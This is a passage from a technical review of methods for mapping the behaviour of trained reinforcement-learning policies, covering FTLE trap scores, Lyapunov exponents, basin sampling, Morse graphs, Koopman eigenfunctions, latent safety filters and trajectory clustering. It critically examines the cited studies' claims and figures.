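| U-shaped obstacle | 0.0101 | 0.0911 | 1.2258 | 0.0727 | Temporary stops, not traps |

The trap scores fall enormously with training. In the scattered-blocks world, both were above 500 for the untrained agent. But Nasir and Zenati interpret the final values inconsistently. They take 0.0544 to mean no persistent traps and 0.0550 to mean one, but they also take 0.0727, the highest of the three, to mean none.

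By their definition, any score above zero confirms a real trap, but their algorithm supports a slightly weaker claim. Every new run from a given peak starts in the same cell and follows the same deterministic rule, so either all the runs reach the goal or none do. A positive score therefore means that from at least one peak, the agent did not reach the goal in the time allowed. This holds for all three trained policies. The agent may have been slow rather than stuck, and only a longer run could settle that.

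A more serious problem with boundary repulsion is that it does not always distinguish a trained agent from an untrained one. In the scattered-blocks world, the untrained agent scored slightly better (0.0845) than the trained one (0.0807). Its score was also within the range of 0.08 to 0.11 that Nasir and Zenati call healthy. In the other two worlds, training raised the score about tenfold or more.

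The reason may be that the FTLE measures sensitivity to the starting state, not obstacle avoidance. It is high beside a wall if neighbouring trajectories pass it safely on different sides, but also if one reaches the goal and the other gets stuck. A policy that brings every trajectory to the goal within the window, and keeps it there, would score zero because all starts would have the same endpoint. Nasir and Zenati also prove in the same paper that a low FTLE makes a policy robust to small changes in the state, which is hard to reconcile with treating a low score near obstacles as a weakness.

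The published algorithm also doesn't fully specify the calculation at the cells this score uses. It computes endpoints only for free cells, then compares each cell with its neighbours in two fixed directions. If one of those neighbours is an obstacle, the result depends on whatever placeholder value the program stores for it. This might partly explain why an untrained agent can score so high in a world full of blocks.

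### Three continuous tasks and a certificate

Nasir and Zenati then analysed pre-trained policies for three standard control problems. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The FTLE field has ridges along the valley walls and a spiral that matches the rocking, and both trap scores are 0. Both scores are also 0 in Pendulum, where the policy swings a pendulum upright and balances it. In Lunar Lander, where the policy has to land a small spacecraft on a pad, both are 3.90, and Nasir and Zenati conclude that the policy is demonstrably unsafe.

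That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. A lander's state has eight numbers, but the analysis varies only the horizontal and vertical position and sets the velocities, the angle and the leg contacts to zero. Every trajectory therefore starts with the lander upright and motionless in the air, which may be rare in an ordinary landing. The test for persistence is even weaker, because a peak on a map of positions doesn't specify the other six numbers needed to restart the lander from there.

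The score's numerator adds up all the peaks outside the goal, while its denominator is the count in a single cell. Many small peaks could therefore produce a score of 3.90, so it also doesn't mean that traps catch four times as many landers as the pad does. Nasir and Zenati argue that their analysis reveals a flaw that the reward would not, but they don't compare it with how often the policy lands successfully from its normal starts, which they could have measured with a few hundred ordinary rollouts.

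They also derive a guarantee. If σ_max is the highest FTLE anywhere in a convex region, then for any two starts a and b in it,

‖Φ(b) − Φ(a)‖ ≤ e^(σ_max n) ‖b − a‖

To keep the endpoints within a distance ε of each other, it is enough to start them less than δ = ε e^(−σ_max n) apart. For the pendulum, Nasir and Zenati take a circle of radius 1.6 around the balanced state, where they find σ_max ≈ 0.7158 over n = 20 steps, and choose ε = 0.05:

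- σ_max n = 0.7158 × 20 = 14.316
- e^14.316 ≈ 1.65 million
- δ = 0.05 / 1.65 million ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻⁸

The guarantee covers only perturbations smaller than this. Neural networks commonly use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart just above 1, so a rounding error can be larger than the certified perturbation. No real sensor is nearly that precise. The proof also requires the highest FTLE anywhere in the region, but a computed field gives values only at sampled states and could miss a thin ridge.

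The value of 0.7158 is suspicious. It implies that some gap doubles at every step, although Nasir and Zenati describe the field as low and flat. Two pendulums in this simulator can differ by only about 20 in angle and speed combined, so a gap that grows 1.65-million-fold must start at around 10⁻⁵ or less, far finer than a typical plotting grid. The units may have been mixed up. Twenty steps last one second in this simulator, so if the rate were 0.7158 per second, gaps would grow by a factor of only about 2.05 over those steps. The tolerated perturbation would then be 0.024, a useful guarantee.

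### What happens in the long run

The FTLE describes a starting state over a fixed window. As the window grows without limit, the FTLE becomes the ordinary Lyapunov exponent, which describes the place where the trajectory settles. On the line, every start between −3 and 3 has a long-run exponent of ln 0.8, except 0 and the rare starts that land exactly on 0. The long-run exponent therefore measures whether neighbouring trajectories stay together once they are on the attractor, and no longer shows where the separatrix is.

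A system with N state coordinates has N Lyapunov exponents, called its *Lyapunov spectrum*. The largest is the rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, and the sum is the rate at which the volume of a small cloud of states grows or shrinks. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) classifies a policy as chaotic if its largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative. Nearby trajectories then separate exponentially while staying within a limited region, so a forecast from a slightly wrong starting state eventually becomes useless.

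Young and Pugeault estimated the spectrum with a method that Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published in 1980. For each coordinate, the procedure makes a copy of the starting state displaced by 10⁻⁴, then runs the copies alongside the original. Every ten steps, it records how much each displacement has grown, makes the displacements perpendicular to one another again and resets them to their original length. Without these adjustments, the displacements would soon reach the size of the whole region and stop growing, and they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth. After 1,000 steps, the average logarithm of each displacement's growth per step gives one exponent. They repeated this from 20 starting states for each trained policy.

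They tested three training methods, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated control tasks, with three training runs for each combination. Two of the tasks involve balancing a pole on a cart, and one involves moving a point mass to a target. In three others, a two-legged walker has to stand, walk or run, and in the last, a "cheetah" has to run.

On the three simpler tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents, so small perturbations died out. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic even on these tasks. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three methods produced chaos. A controller that took no action had a largest exponent of zero on every task, so the chaos came from the trained policies rather than from the robots' bodies alone.

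The exponents are large enough for small differences in state to become large within a single run. Dreamer V3's walking policy had an average exponent of 0.1614, and at that rate a gap of 10⁻⁴ grows to 1 in ln(10,000)/0.1614 ≈ 57 steps. This fits Young and Pugeault's result for a walker trained with SAC, where changing the torso's initial angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different behaviour after about 50 steps.

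### High rewards from chaotic policies

A chaotic policy can still perform very well. Dreamer V3 scored 979 out of 1,000 on balancing the pole and 973 on keeping the walker standing, although its exponents were positive on both tasks. On the pole task, the trajectories kept moving within a small, high-reward region instead of settling at a single state.

Young and Pugeault (2026) argue in *GIFT* that neighbouring trajectories separate because rewards often leave part of the state free. The reward for making a simulated humanoid walk depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. Two humanoids can score the same while one leads with its left foot and the other with its right, so the reward does little to push their limbs back into step. On the pole and point-mass tasks, the reward favours one fixed location, so training pushes the policy to correct every deviation.

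However, the reward can also be chaotic. Young and Pugeault (2024) treated the sequence of rewards as a trajectory and computed its exponent, which was positive on the walker and cheetah tasks. For one SAC walker with a good average score, tiny changes to the starting state caused large swings in the total reward. A positive reward exponent doesn't measure how low the reward will go, so it can't replace looking at the worst runs.

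### Training policies to be less sensitive

In the same paper, Young and Pugeault tried to reduce the chaos during training. Dreamer V3 learns a model that predicts possible futures, so they sampled three futures from each state and penalised the policy for how much these differed. The table gives the results, with the largest exponent in each case.

| Task | Reward, ordinary | Reward, penalised | Exponent, ordinary | Exponent, penalised | Effect on reward when observations are noisy |
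|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 870 | 881 | 0.033 | −0.028 | Not shown |
| Pole balancing | 979 | 971 | 0.025 | 0.023 | Better |
| Pole swing-up | 781 | 866 | 0.015 | 0.024 | Better |
| Walker, stand | 973 | 962 | 0.169 | 0.065 | Similar |
| Walker, walk | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.141 | Better |
| Walker, run | 646 | 698 | 0.135 | 0.111 | Better |
| Cheetah, run | 738 | 675 | 0.034 | 0.028 | Similar |

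The penalty reduced the exponent on six of the seven tasks, but only the point mass stopped being chaotic. Young and Pugeault credit the greater stability for the better scores under noise, but the table gives little support for this. On pole swing-up, the policy scored better under noise even though the exponent rose. On the standing task, the exponent fell by more than half, but the score under noise did not improve. The penalty may help in some other way, for example by keeping the policy in states that its model predicts well.

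*GIFT* takes a more direct approach. Young and Pugeault run a trained policy from 128 starts and keep the trajectory with the highest reward. They then continue training with a new reward. At each step, they find the point on that trajectory nearest to the current observation, and the reward depends on how close the next observation is to the point that follows it. The reward now takes in every observed coordinate, including limb positions.

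This worked very well for policies trained with SAC. The exponent for the walking humanoid fell from 0.1918 to 0.0034, while its task reward rose slightly, from 920 to 940. A gap of 10⁻⁴ would grow to 1 in about 48 steps at the old rate and about 2,700 at the new one, which is longer than the 1,000-step episodes. In one example, the humanoid fell over under the original policy but stayed upright under the retrained one from the same start.

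The exponents are still positive, but for walking robots the largest exponent can't go much below zero. A robot that starts a centimetre further along a flat floor stays a centimetre ahead even if its gait is perfectly regular, which gives an exponent of zero.

The gains were much smaller for policies trained with PPO, another common method. The exponent for the walking two-legged robot rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526, a change within the uncertainty, and its reward fell from 961 to 904. The PPO humanoids had low exponents from the start but had never learned their tasks, so a low exponent can also occur in a robot that consistently fails. The walking humanoid scored 28 out of 1,000 before the extra training and 4 after it, while its exponent fell from 0.0117 to 0.0048.

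### Training that removes sensitivity

Chaos isn't a general feature of trained policies. Li and colleagues found that, in their recurrent policies for mazes and video games, pairs of slightly different runs converged over 1,000 steps under trained networks and diverged under random ones. But the resets between episodes in these tasks erase any difference in the agent's position, while a walker carries every error forward. The contrast with walkers may therefore come from the tasks as much as from the networks.

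A brief rise in sensitivity can also reflect a useful choice. *UF-RNN* (2025) computed Lyapunov exponents for the futures that a door-opening robot's network predicted at each step. The exponents peaked where the task could branch, such as when the robot grasped the doorknob. A version trained without noise had a low, nearly constant exponent, and its hidden state stayed near a single attractor instead of exploring other ways to move.

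### What remains predictable

Chaos limits forecasts of individual trajectories, but not necessarily forecasts of how often events occur. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, illustrate this with the logistic map, s → ms(1 − s). For suitable values of m, trajectories from two nearby starts soon diverge, yet the share of time a trajectory spends in each part of the range settles to a fixed value. Similarly, an analyst who cannot predict where a walker's left foot will be in 200 steps may still be able to estimate how often the walker falls.

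Rudd-Jones and colleagues prove a version of this for returns, which are sums of rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Suppose moving the state a small distance changes the probability distribution of the next state by at most K times that distance. If γK is below 1 and rewards vary smoothly, nearby states have similar distributions of returns, even when individual trajectories diverge.

This result depends on noise. In a deterministic world that the agent observes fully, K is the largest factor by which one step of the closed-loop map can stretch a gap. Young and Pugeault's simulations are deterministic, and an exponent of 0.1614 requires a K of at least e^0.1614 ≈ 1.18. With a typical γ of 0.99, the guarantee holds only if K is no more than about 1.01, so it doesn't cover their walkers. Real robots might meet its conditions because their sensors are noisy.

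Forecasts of individual trajectories based on the network's internals have the same limit. If a simplified circuit reproduced the walking policy's actions with an error that shifted the state by 10⁻⁴, its predicted trajectory would separate from the real one after roughly 57 steps. The circuit could still correctly explain why the policy moves its legs as it does, but testing it would require comparing single actions, short runs or long-run frequencies.

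## Basins and boundaries in high-dimensional state spaces

The state of a simulated humanoid can have 67 coordinates, so even a grid with two intervals per coordinate would have 2⁶⁷ cells, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰. A two-dimensional slice takes little computation to map, but the map covers only starting states in that slice. Randomly sampled starting states can come from anywhere in the space, but they can miss a small basin.

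### How many random starts it takes

If a basin fills a fraction p of the starts, n random rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≈ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

A basin that covers one per cent of starting states takes about 300 rollouts to find, and one that covers a millionth takes about three million. At ten seconds each, three million rollouts take nearly a year, which is feasible on many simulators running in parallel but not on one real robot. Conversely, if 1,000 rollouts from random starting states all succeed, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 starting states lead to failure.

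The number of dimensions affects how easily small basins arise, although it doesn't appear in this formula. A basin that covers half the range of every coordinate fills a quarter of a two-dimensional space and about a millionth of a 20-dimensional one. The fraction p also depends on how the analyst samples starting states, because a posture that almost never comes up at random may be common after a robot trips.

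A basin's shape can mislead an analyst too. Groisman (2026), in *The tentacles landscape*, studies n clock hands in a ring, where each hand turns towards its two neighbours. In a stable state, the angle changes by the same amount from each hand to the next and makes q full turns around the ring. Groisman proves that, for a large ring, the share of random starts that end in the state with q turns is about

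√(6/πn) e^(−6q²/n)

With 100 hands there are 99 stable states, but by this formula the 21 with |q| ≤ 10 attract more than 99.9 per cent of random starts. An analyst who ran 1,000 rollouts would probably see none of the other 78.

Sampling only near each attractor also gives a misleading picture of its basin. With 100 hands, the largest ball around the q = 0 state that fits inside its basin has a radius of about 2.2, but a typical starting point in that basin is about 18 away from the state. Nearly all of the basin lies in long, thin tentacles that wind between the other basins. Robin Delabays and colleagues sampled near the attractors and concluded that basin sizes shrink as e^(−k|q|), not e^(−kq²). *Basins with tentacles* (Zhang and Strogatz, 2021) attributes the discrepancy to local samples missing the tentacles. Someone who tests a robot only by nudging it out of its usual posture could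 misjudge the size of its basin in the same way.

Zhang and Strogatz expect basins with tentacles to be common in high-dimensional systems with a modest number of attractors. *Rare but stable* (2026) describes an exception, a model of moving oscillators in which some rare states have compact basins without tentacles, so trajectories that start far from these states never reach them. None of this work covers trained policies, so we don't know which shape their failure basins usually have.

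### Morse graphs

A coarse grid can still give a correct map if the analyst allows states in the same cell to go to different places. In *Morse Graphs*, Vieira, Granados and colleagues (2022) run short trajectories from each cell and draw an arrow from that cell to every cell that one of its states might reach. Each of Dash's cells had only one arrow because it was a single state.

If we divide the line from −1.5 to 1.5 into three cells, with boundaries at −0.5 and 0.5, and run the policy for 20 steps, every state in the right cell ends up close to 1, so that cell's only arrow points to itself. The left cell also points only to itself. States that start in the middle cell end up spread from about −0.98 to 0.98, so it has arrows to all three cells.

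The analyst then merges any cells that can reach one another and keeps only the groups that trajectories can return to. This gives the *Morse graph*, in which arrows between groups never form a loop. Groups with no arrows to other groups contain the attractors. On the line, the left and right cells contain the attractors −1 and 1, while the middle cell is undecided because it leads to both. A finer grid would shrink the undecided region to the area right around 0.

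In practice, the analyst runs trajectories only from each cell's corners and adds a safety margin around the endpoints. The margin is half the cell's diameter multiplied by L, an upper bound on how much the flow map can stretch a distance. If L is large enough, the graph contains every possible transition. But a policy that stretches distances strongly, such as a chaotic walker, needs such wide margins that most cells may become undecided.

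### Compressing the state first

Morse graphs are efficient in low dimensions. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) reports using them to recover 97 per cent of a pendulum's true basin from 120,000 simulation steps, while a neural-network method needed 667 million steps to recover 98 per cent. The grid limits them in higher dimensions, because each added coordinate multiplies the number of cells. An example in the paper splits the first coordinate into five intervals and every other coordinate into three. With 12 coordinates, that makes 5 × 3¹¹, or about 886,000 cells (the paper says about two million).

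MORALS avoids the large grid by training three networks on recorded trajectories. An *encoder* compresses each state into a few *latent* coordinates, usually two. A *decoder* rebuilds the state from them, and a third network predicts the latent coordinates a fixed time later. The analyst then builds the Morse graph in the latent space, using only the cells that contain encoded states from the data and the cells immediately next to those. This takes about 2,000 cells in the 12-coordinate example. The analyst labels an attractor as a success if it contains the final states of successful runs. To classify a new starting state, the analyst encodes it and looks up which basin its cell belongs to.

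Vieira and colleagues tested this on simple feedback controllers (LQR) and on policies trained by reinforcement learning (SAC and PPO). Precision and recall in the table are for predicting success, whereas Dash's are for predicting failure. The F-score combines precision and recall. The last column gives the F-score of a baseline that predicts success for every start.

| System and controller | State coordinates | Starts that succeed | Precision | Recall | F-score | F-score of always predicting success |
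|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, LQR | 4 | 15–35% | 94% | 85% | 89% | 26–52% |
| Pole on a cart, LQR | 5 | 15–35% | 86% | 77% | 81% | 26–52% |
| Humanoid getting up, SAC | 67 | 80–90% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 89–95% |
| Three-fingered hand pushing a cube, PPO | 96 | 80–90% | 90% | 97% | 93% | 89–95% |
| Humanoid with limited speed, SAC | 67 | 50–65% | 78% | 96% | 86% | 67–79% |
| Hand lifting a cube, PPO | 54 | 50–65% | 65% | 100% | 78% | 67–79% |

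MORALS clearly works on the two simple controllers, but its high scores on learned policies mostly reflect how often those policies succeed. With three latent coordinates instead of two, MORALS put the humanoid's entire latent space in the success basin, so it always predicted success, yet its F-score rose from 91 to 94 per cent. Its precision was 89 per cent, so about 89 per cent of the test starts must have succeeded. By these figures, the two-coordinate map placed only about a quarter of the failing starts outside the success basin.

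The results for the humanoid with limited speed are better evidence, because the published figures imply that MORALS excluded between half and three quarters of the failing starts from the predicted basin of success. If the policy for the hand lifting a cube succeeds from 65 per cent of starts, the results for that task are no better than always predicting success. Vieira and colleagues suggest that noisy cameras and missing features made that dataset harder to model.

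Widening the safety margin by doubling L raised precision for the first humanoid by only one percentage point, to 92 per cent, and cut recall from 91 to 56 per cent. The margin allows for error within the latent grid, but not for the encoder placing a starting state that leads to failure among those that lead to success. The graph is therefore rigorous only for the learned latent dynamics. MORALS also needs data from both sides of the boundary, and Vieira and colleagues restarted any training run that yielded fewer than two attractors.

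### How many dimensions a trained policy uses

Compressing 67 coordinates into two can work only if the policy's states can be described with fewer than 67. A walking robot, for example, may move its hips, knees and ankles in a fixed relation to one another, so a few numbers describe its whole posture.

Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) prove in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* that, under certain conditions, the states that trained policies reach within a short time from a given state lie close to a surface with at most 2dₐ + 1 dimensions. Here dₐ is the number of action coordinates, such as the number of joints a robot can drive. The bound does not depend on the number of state coordinates.

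The bound comes from expanding the motion over a short time t. The actions can push the state in dₐ directions. As the state moves, the effect of each push changes, which adds up to dₐ more directions. The environment's own drift traces a curve and adds one. (The paper's proof sketch arrives at 2dₐ + 2 once t can vary, although the theorem says 2dₐ + 1.)

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The environment is deterministic, and the state's velocity is a drift term plus a sum of pushes, each proportional to one action coordinate.
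- The policy is a two-layer network, simplified so that its output is linear in the weights, and its width tends to infinity.
- Training takes very small steps and has access to the exact gradient of each action's value.
- All trajectories start from the same state and are short, with an error that grows as the cube of their length.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the bound on four simulated robots, using policies with a single hidden layer trained by DDPG, a common method for continuous actions. They pooled states from several training runs and estimated the dimension by comparing each state's distances to its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first for half of the points in one dimension, but for only about one point in a thousand in ten dimensions. All four estimates were below 2dₐ + 1 and far below the number of state coordinates.

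Another test used a linear system with one action coordinate and between 3 and 10 state coordinates. A controller that can vary its action freely over time can steer this system to any state. But the states reached by 1,000 random network policies had an estimated dimension of at most 3, so the limit came from the policies rather than the system.

If the states that matter lie near a surface with few dimensions, an analyst has to grid or sample only that surface, but the theorem doesn't guarantee so few dimensions. For a simulated cheetah with six driven joints, the bound is 13 dimensions, and a grid with ten intervals per dimension would still have ten trillion cells. The theorem also applies to many policies run from one start, whereas a basin map has to follow one policy from many starts. Those starts can fill the whole space, even though a deterministic policy traces only a curve from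 each one.

The robot experiments are more relevant because they used whole trajectories, but these came from ordinary runs of trained policies. A shove can push a robot's state off the low-dimensional surface, and the robot may then fail in a way that never occurred in those runs. Low dimension is therefore a better reason to expect a compact map of normal behaviour than of failures.

### A function that is zero on the boundary

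An analyst who knows one starting state from which the policy succeeds and one from which it fails can find a point on a boundary by bisection. The analyst runs the policy from the midpoint of the line between the two states, keeps the half whose ends still have different outcomes, and repeats. Twenty rollouts shrink the gap by a factor of about a million, regardless of the number of dimensions, provided that the states along the line are physically possible. However, this finds only one point, and a boundary in a 67-dimensional state space is a 66-dimensional surface.

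To describe the whole surface, Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, train a network to output one number, ψ, for each state, such that ψ is zero exactly on the separatrix. They look for a function that grows at a fixed rate λ along every trajectory:

ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0)) e^(λt)

A function with this property is called a *Koopman eigenfunction*. Their first example is dx/dt = x − x³, the continuous-time version of the policy on a line. With λ = 1, a solution is

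ψ(x) = x/√|1 − x²|

At x = 0.5, ψ is about 0.577. One unit of time (ten of the earlier steps) later, x is about 0.843 and ψ is about 1.569, which is e times its earlier value.

At x = 0 the state does not move, so ψ cannot change there and satisfies its growth rule only if it is zero. In higher dimensions, a trajectory on the separatrix typically converges to an unstable fixed point, and ψ must be zero along the whole trajectory for the same reason. The state is also stationary at the attractors, but ψ is infinite there, as the formula shows at −1 and 1.

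An analyst can also use the size of ψ to estimate how long a trajectory will take to leave the boundary. From x = 0.01, ψ takes ln(100) ≈ 4.6 units of time to reach 1, or about 46 steps. From x = 0.5, it takes about 0.55 units, or between five and six steps.

The condition on ψ is equivalent to an equation that holds at each state separately:

∇ψ(x) · v(x) = λψ(x)

where v(x) is the velocity of the state. Training therefore needs the velocity at many sampled states but no long rollouts. The network minimises the error in this equation, but several unhelpful functions also satisfy it:

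- A function that is zero everywhere has no error. Dabholkar and Barak divide the error by what it would be if the two sides came from different, randomly paired states, which rules this solution out.
- A function can be zero throughout one basin. They add a penalty that pushes the average of ψ towards zero, so that it takes opposite signs in different basins.
- With several boundaries, a function can pick up one and ignore the rest. They train several networks on samples from different places and combine the results.

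In an 11-dimensional model of gut bacteria, the zero line of ψ closely followed the true boundary in a two-dimensional slice. A second test used a recurrent network with 64 units that had learned to remember one bit. Random curves were drawn between its two attractors, and simulations from 100 points on each curve showed where the outcome changed. The zeros of ψ agreed well with these crossings. They also helped find a change that would flip the memory and was smaller than the one needed when pushing the state straight towards the other attractor.

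Neither test involved a policy acting in an environment. A simulator could supply the velocities, but they jump when a robot's foot hits the floor, which might make ψ hard to learn. Dabholkar and Barak give no guarantee of the boundary's accuracy. In the 64-unit test, they sampled around a boundary point they had already found by bisection between known attractors, so this procedure would not reveal an unknown basin.

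### Generating points near the boundary

Another approach needs only initial states and their outcomes. In *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks*, Shena, Kaloudis and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to predict which attractor an initial state leads to in the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection with a parameter r. Accuracy was about 97 per cent at r = 12 and r = 16, but fell to about 88 per cent at r = 20, where the basins are finely mixed near parts of the boundary. They report no substantial benefit from a more complex network.

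Crabtree, Georgiou and colleagues added a second stage in *Generative Learning of Separatrices* (August 2026). They run the classifier several times on each starting point, switching off a different random set of units each time, and measure how uncertain the averaged prediction is. They treat the most uncertain tenth of the starting points as a rough separatrix, then train a score-based generative model, the kind that turns noise into images, to produce more such points.

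On the Lorenz system at r = 20, the generator reduced the average distance between the estimated boundary points and a boundary calculated from the equations from 3.05 to 1.58. It also raised the share of the calculated boundary that had a generated point nearby from 96.7 to 99 per cent. The largest distance barely changed, from 20.9 to 20.58. The two attractors are only about 20 apart, so some points were still very far off.

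The method always returns a tenth of the starts, even if the true boundary is much thinner or the classifier is uncertain for another reason. Crabtree and colleagues warn that high uncertainty can result from a lack of training data. They present the method as suitable for high-dimensional systems but tested it only in two and three dimensions, and not on policies. If no training start falls in a rare basin, the classifier has no label for it, so the problem of the three million rollouts remains.

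### When the policy sees only images

A single camera image usually can't serve as the state, because the same image can be followed by different images. For example, an image of a pendulum shows where it is but not which way it is swinging.

If the analyst has a simulator, the physical state can stay the state. The simulator draws the image for s, the policy chooses an action from the image, and the environment moves to the next state:

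f(s) = T(s, π(image(s)))

If the state determines the camera image, the closed-loop map can be written in terms of the state alone, without the image or the action. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) uses this approach to compute every starting state from which a vision-based controller ends in failure. The analyst can then look at the images from those trajectories instead of searching through all possible images. Anything else that changes the image and might affect the policy, such as lighting, must either stay fixed or become another state coordinate.

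An analyst without access to the physical state can use several consecutive images instead. *V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) reduces each image to a silhouette, encodes a short sequence of silhouettes as latent coordinates and builds a Morse graph from them. Its tests, run in simulation, covered LQR controllers and learned policies, including two that acted from images. Using three latent coordinates instead of two raised the F-score in every case, for example from 0.54 to 0.84 on the humanoid and from 0.24 to 0.84 on a pole-balancing policy that used images.

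The image version scored 0.84 on the humanoid, below the original MORALS's 0.91, but it was better at finding failures. Its precision was 1.00, meaning that no failing start in the test set landed in the success basin, but the basin left out 27 per cent of the successful starts. The training also used the outcome labels to push successes and failures apart. With noise in the images, the F-scores fell to 0.26 with two coordinates and 0.30 with three.

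An analyst can also take the state from a world model, a network that predicts future observations or their latent coordinates. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a world model whose latent state has 544 numbers, too many to calculate exactly which states lead to failure. A world model's predictions can also be wrong where training data are missing. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a model whose training data never showed the robot entering the failure region. Imagined rollouts from such a model could miss that basin no matter how many starting states an analyst tried.

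An encoder can also discard the information that separates two basins. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) that if a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent coordinates, nothing computed from those coordinates can tell them apart. A different encoder might preserve the distinction if the images differ, but no encoder can recover it if they look the same.

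Mootz and colleagues measure the damage by dividing the latent coordinates and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 30 of 100 safe transitions share a cell with an unsafe transition, the overlap is 0.3, and a safety filter that makes one decision per cell would have to block at least those 30 to block every unsafe transition in the data. The overlap depends on cell size, and is always zero when the cells are small enough to hold one transition each, so we can only use it to compare encoders at the same resolution.

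One study compared three ways of using safety labels in a visual navigation task. The first trains a classifier on the latent coordinates of an unchanged world model, the second includes the labels in the world model's training, and the third trains a separate encoder on the labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. Under the same limit on accepted unsafe actions, its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

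## Grouping trajectories into kinds of behaviour

Two trajectories can reach the same place by different routes. In Mountain Car, a car that starts with enough speed can drive straight up the hill on its right to the goal. Otherwise it first has to back up the hill on its left to gain energy. A policy that reaches the goal from every start has a single basin, so a basin map can't show which route the car takes or whether it wastes time.

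*Trajectory clustering* groups trajectories, or pieces of them, that are similar along the way. The closed-loop map alone determines the basins, while clusters also depend on how the analyst chooses to measure similarity.

### Clustering a Mountain Car policy

*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) runs a Mountain Car policy from 100 starting states, spread evenly over the possible positions and speeds, until the car reaches the goal. The policy loses one point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal, so faster trips score higher.

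At every step, they recorded the 64 activations in the network's last hidden layer. They then compressed these to 13 numbers with an algorithm called PaCMAP, because 13 directions accounted for about 99.9 per cent of the variation. PaCMAP positions the points in the smaller space to minimise a weighted sum over pairs of points. If d is the squared distance between two points in the new space, a pair that were close neighbours in the original data adds d/(10 + d), and a pair that were not adds 1/(1 + d). Minimising the sum therefore keeps neighbours together and moves other points apart. The sum also includes some pairs at middling distances, to preserve the overall arrangement.

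The clustering then used TRACLUS, an algorithm from 2007. It cuts each trajectory wherever its course changes sharply and treats the pieces as straight segments. To compare two segments, it measures how far apart they lie sideways, how far one is shifted along the other, and the angle between them. Segments with many close neighbours form the cores of clusters, nearby segments join them, and the rest count as noise. TRACLUS labelled many segments as noise here, so Remman and Lekkas added each of these to the cluster with the closest segments.

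Without PaCMAP, this gave 17 clusters, some of which mixed several behaviours. One included the car accelerating right while moving right, and accelerating left while moving in either direction. With PaCMAP there were 42 clusters, which Remman and Lekkas consider more meaningful. But PaCMAP pushes non-neighbours apart, and they chose its main setting by looking for the plot that separated the data most clearly, so some of the extra boundaries may come from PaCMAP rather than the policy.

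### Where the policy wasted time

Remman and Lekkas then plotted the clusters by position and speed. They looked closely at the region where the car has barely enough energy, or slightly too little, to drive straight to the goal. From one start in this region, the policy accelerated right, as if to drive straight to the goal, and then turned back. When they forced it to accelerate left only on the first step, the reward rose from 17 to 22, which means the car arrived five steps sooner. From another start, the policy switched the direction of its acceleration early. Forcing it to accelerate right for the first three steps raised the reward from 37 to 41.

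Each correction shortened the trip from a single hand-picked start by about 6 per cent. Remman and Lekkas don't report whether the same corrections help elsewhere in those clusters. They acknowledge that someone who knew the task could have found these faults without clustering.

The clusters didn't always separate the two routes, either. Two runs began in the same cluster, but one went straight up the right hill and the other went up the left hill first. This is probably because the clusters describe the network's activations, while the route also depends on the hill. Similar activations produce similar actions, but two cars that accelerate in the same way can fall on different sides of the energy threshold.

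The method therefore combines both approaches. It needs the network's internals to form the clusters, but Remman and Lekkas interpret them in terms of position and speed. So the clusters can change even if the flow doesn't, because different hidden activations can produce the same outputs, as in the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied.

### Merging states into a graph

An *abstract policy graph* groups states instead of trajectories. Each node is a set of states that the policy treats alike, and each arrow is labelled with the probability of moving from one set to another. Topin and Veloso (2019) introduced these graphs in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, for states made up of yes-or-no features.

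Their algorithm first groups states by the action the policy takes. It then repeatedly splits a group by the feature that matters most to the states' values, meaning the future reward the policy can expect from them. If a feature is absent in a share p₀ of the group and present in a share p₁, and the average values are q₀ and q₁, its importance is the size of

(q₀ − q₁) √(p₀p₁)

Topin and Veloso tested this on a simulated factory, where the agent makes items needed to make other items and loses one point per step. Suppose half the states in a group include a certain part and are four steps from the end on average, while the other half are ten steps away. The part's importance is then 6 × 0.5 = 3. This is above their cut-off of 1, so the algorithm would split the group.

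With 15 items, the factory has 32,768 states. A graph built from a tenth of the non-final states correctly identified which features mattered in a given state more than 93 per cent of the time. Topin and Veloso also used graphs built from half of the non-final states to predict the agent's later actions. These predictions were consistently correct in a deterministic factory. In a factory where making an item only sometimes used up its parts, the predictions became less accurate with every step ahead.

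Merging states can also make deterministic outcomes look random. On the line with attractors at −1 and 1, suppose one node covers every state from −0.5 to 0.5. Half of these states flow to each attractor, so the graph shows an even chance of reaching either, although each state except 0 always flows to the same one. If the goal were at 1 and the sign of x were one of the features, Topin and Veloso's algorithm would split this node, because states on the two sides of 0 have different values. But it could still merge two routes that take equally long and begin with the same action.

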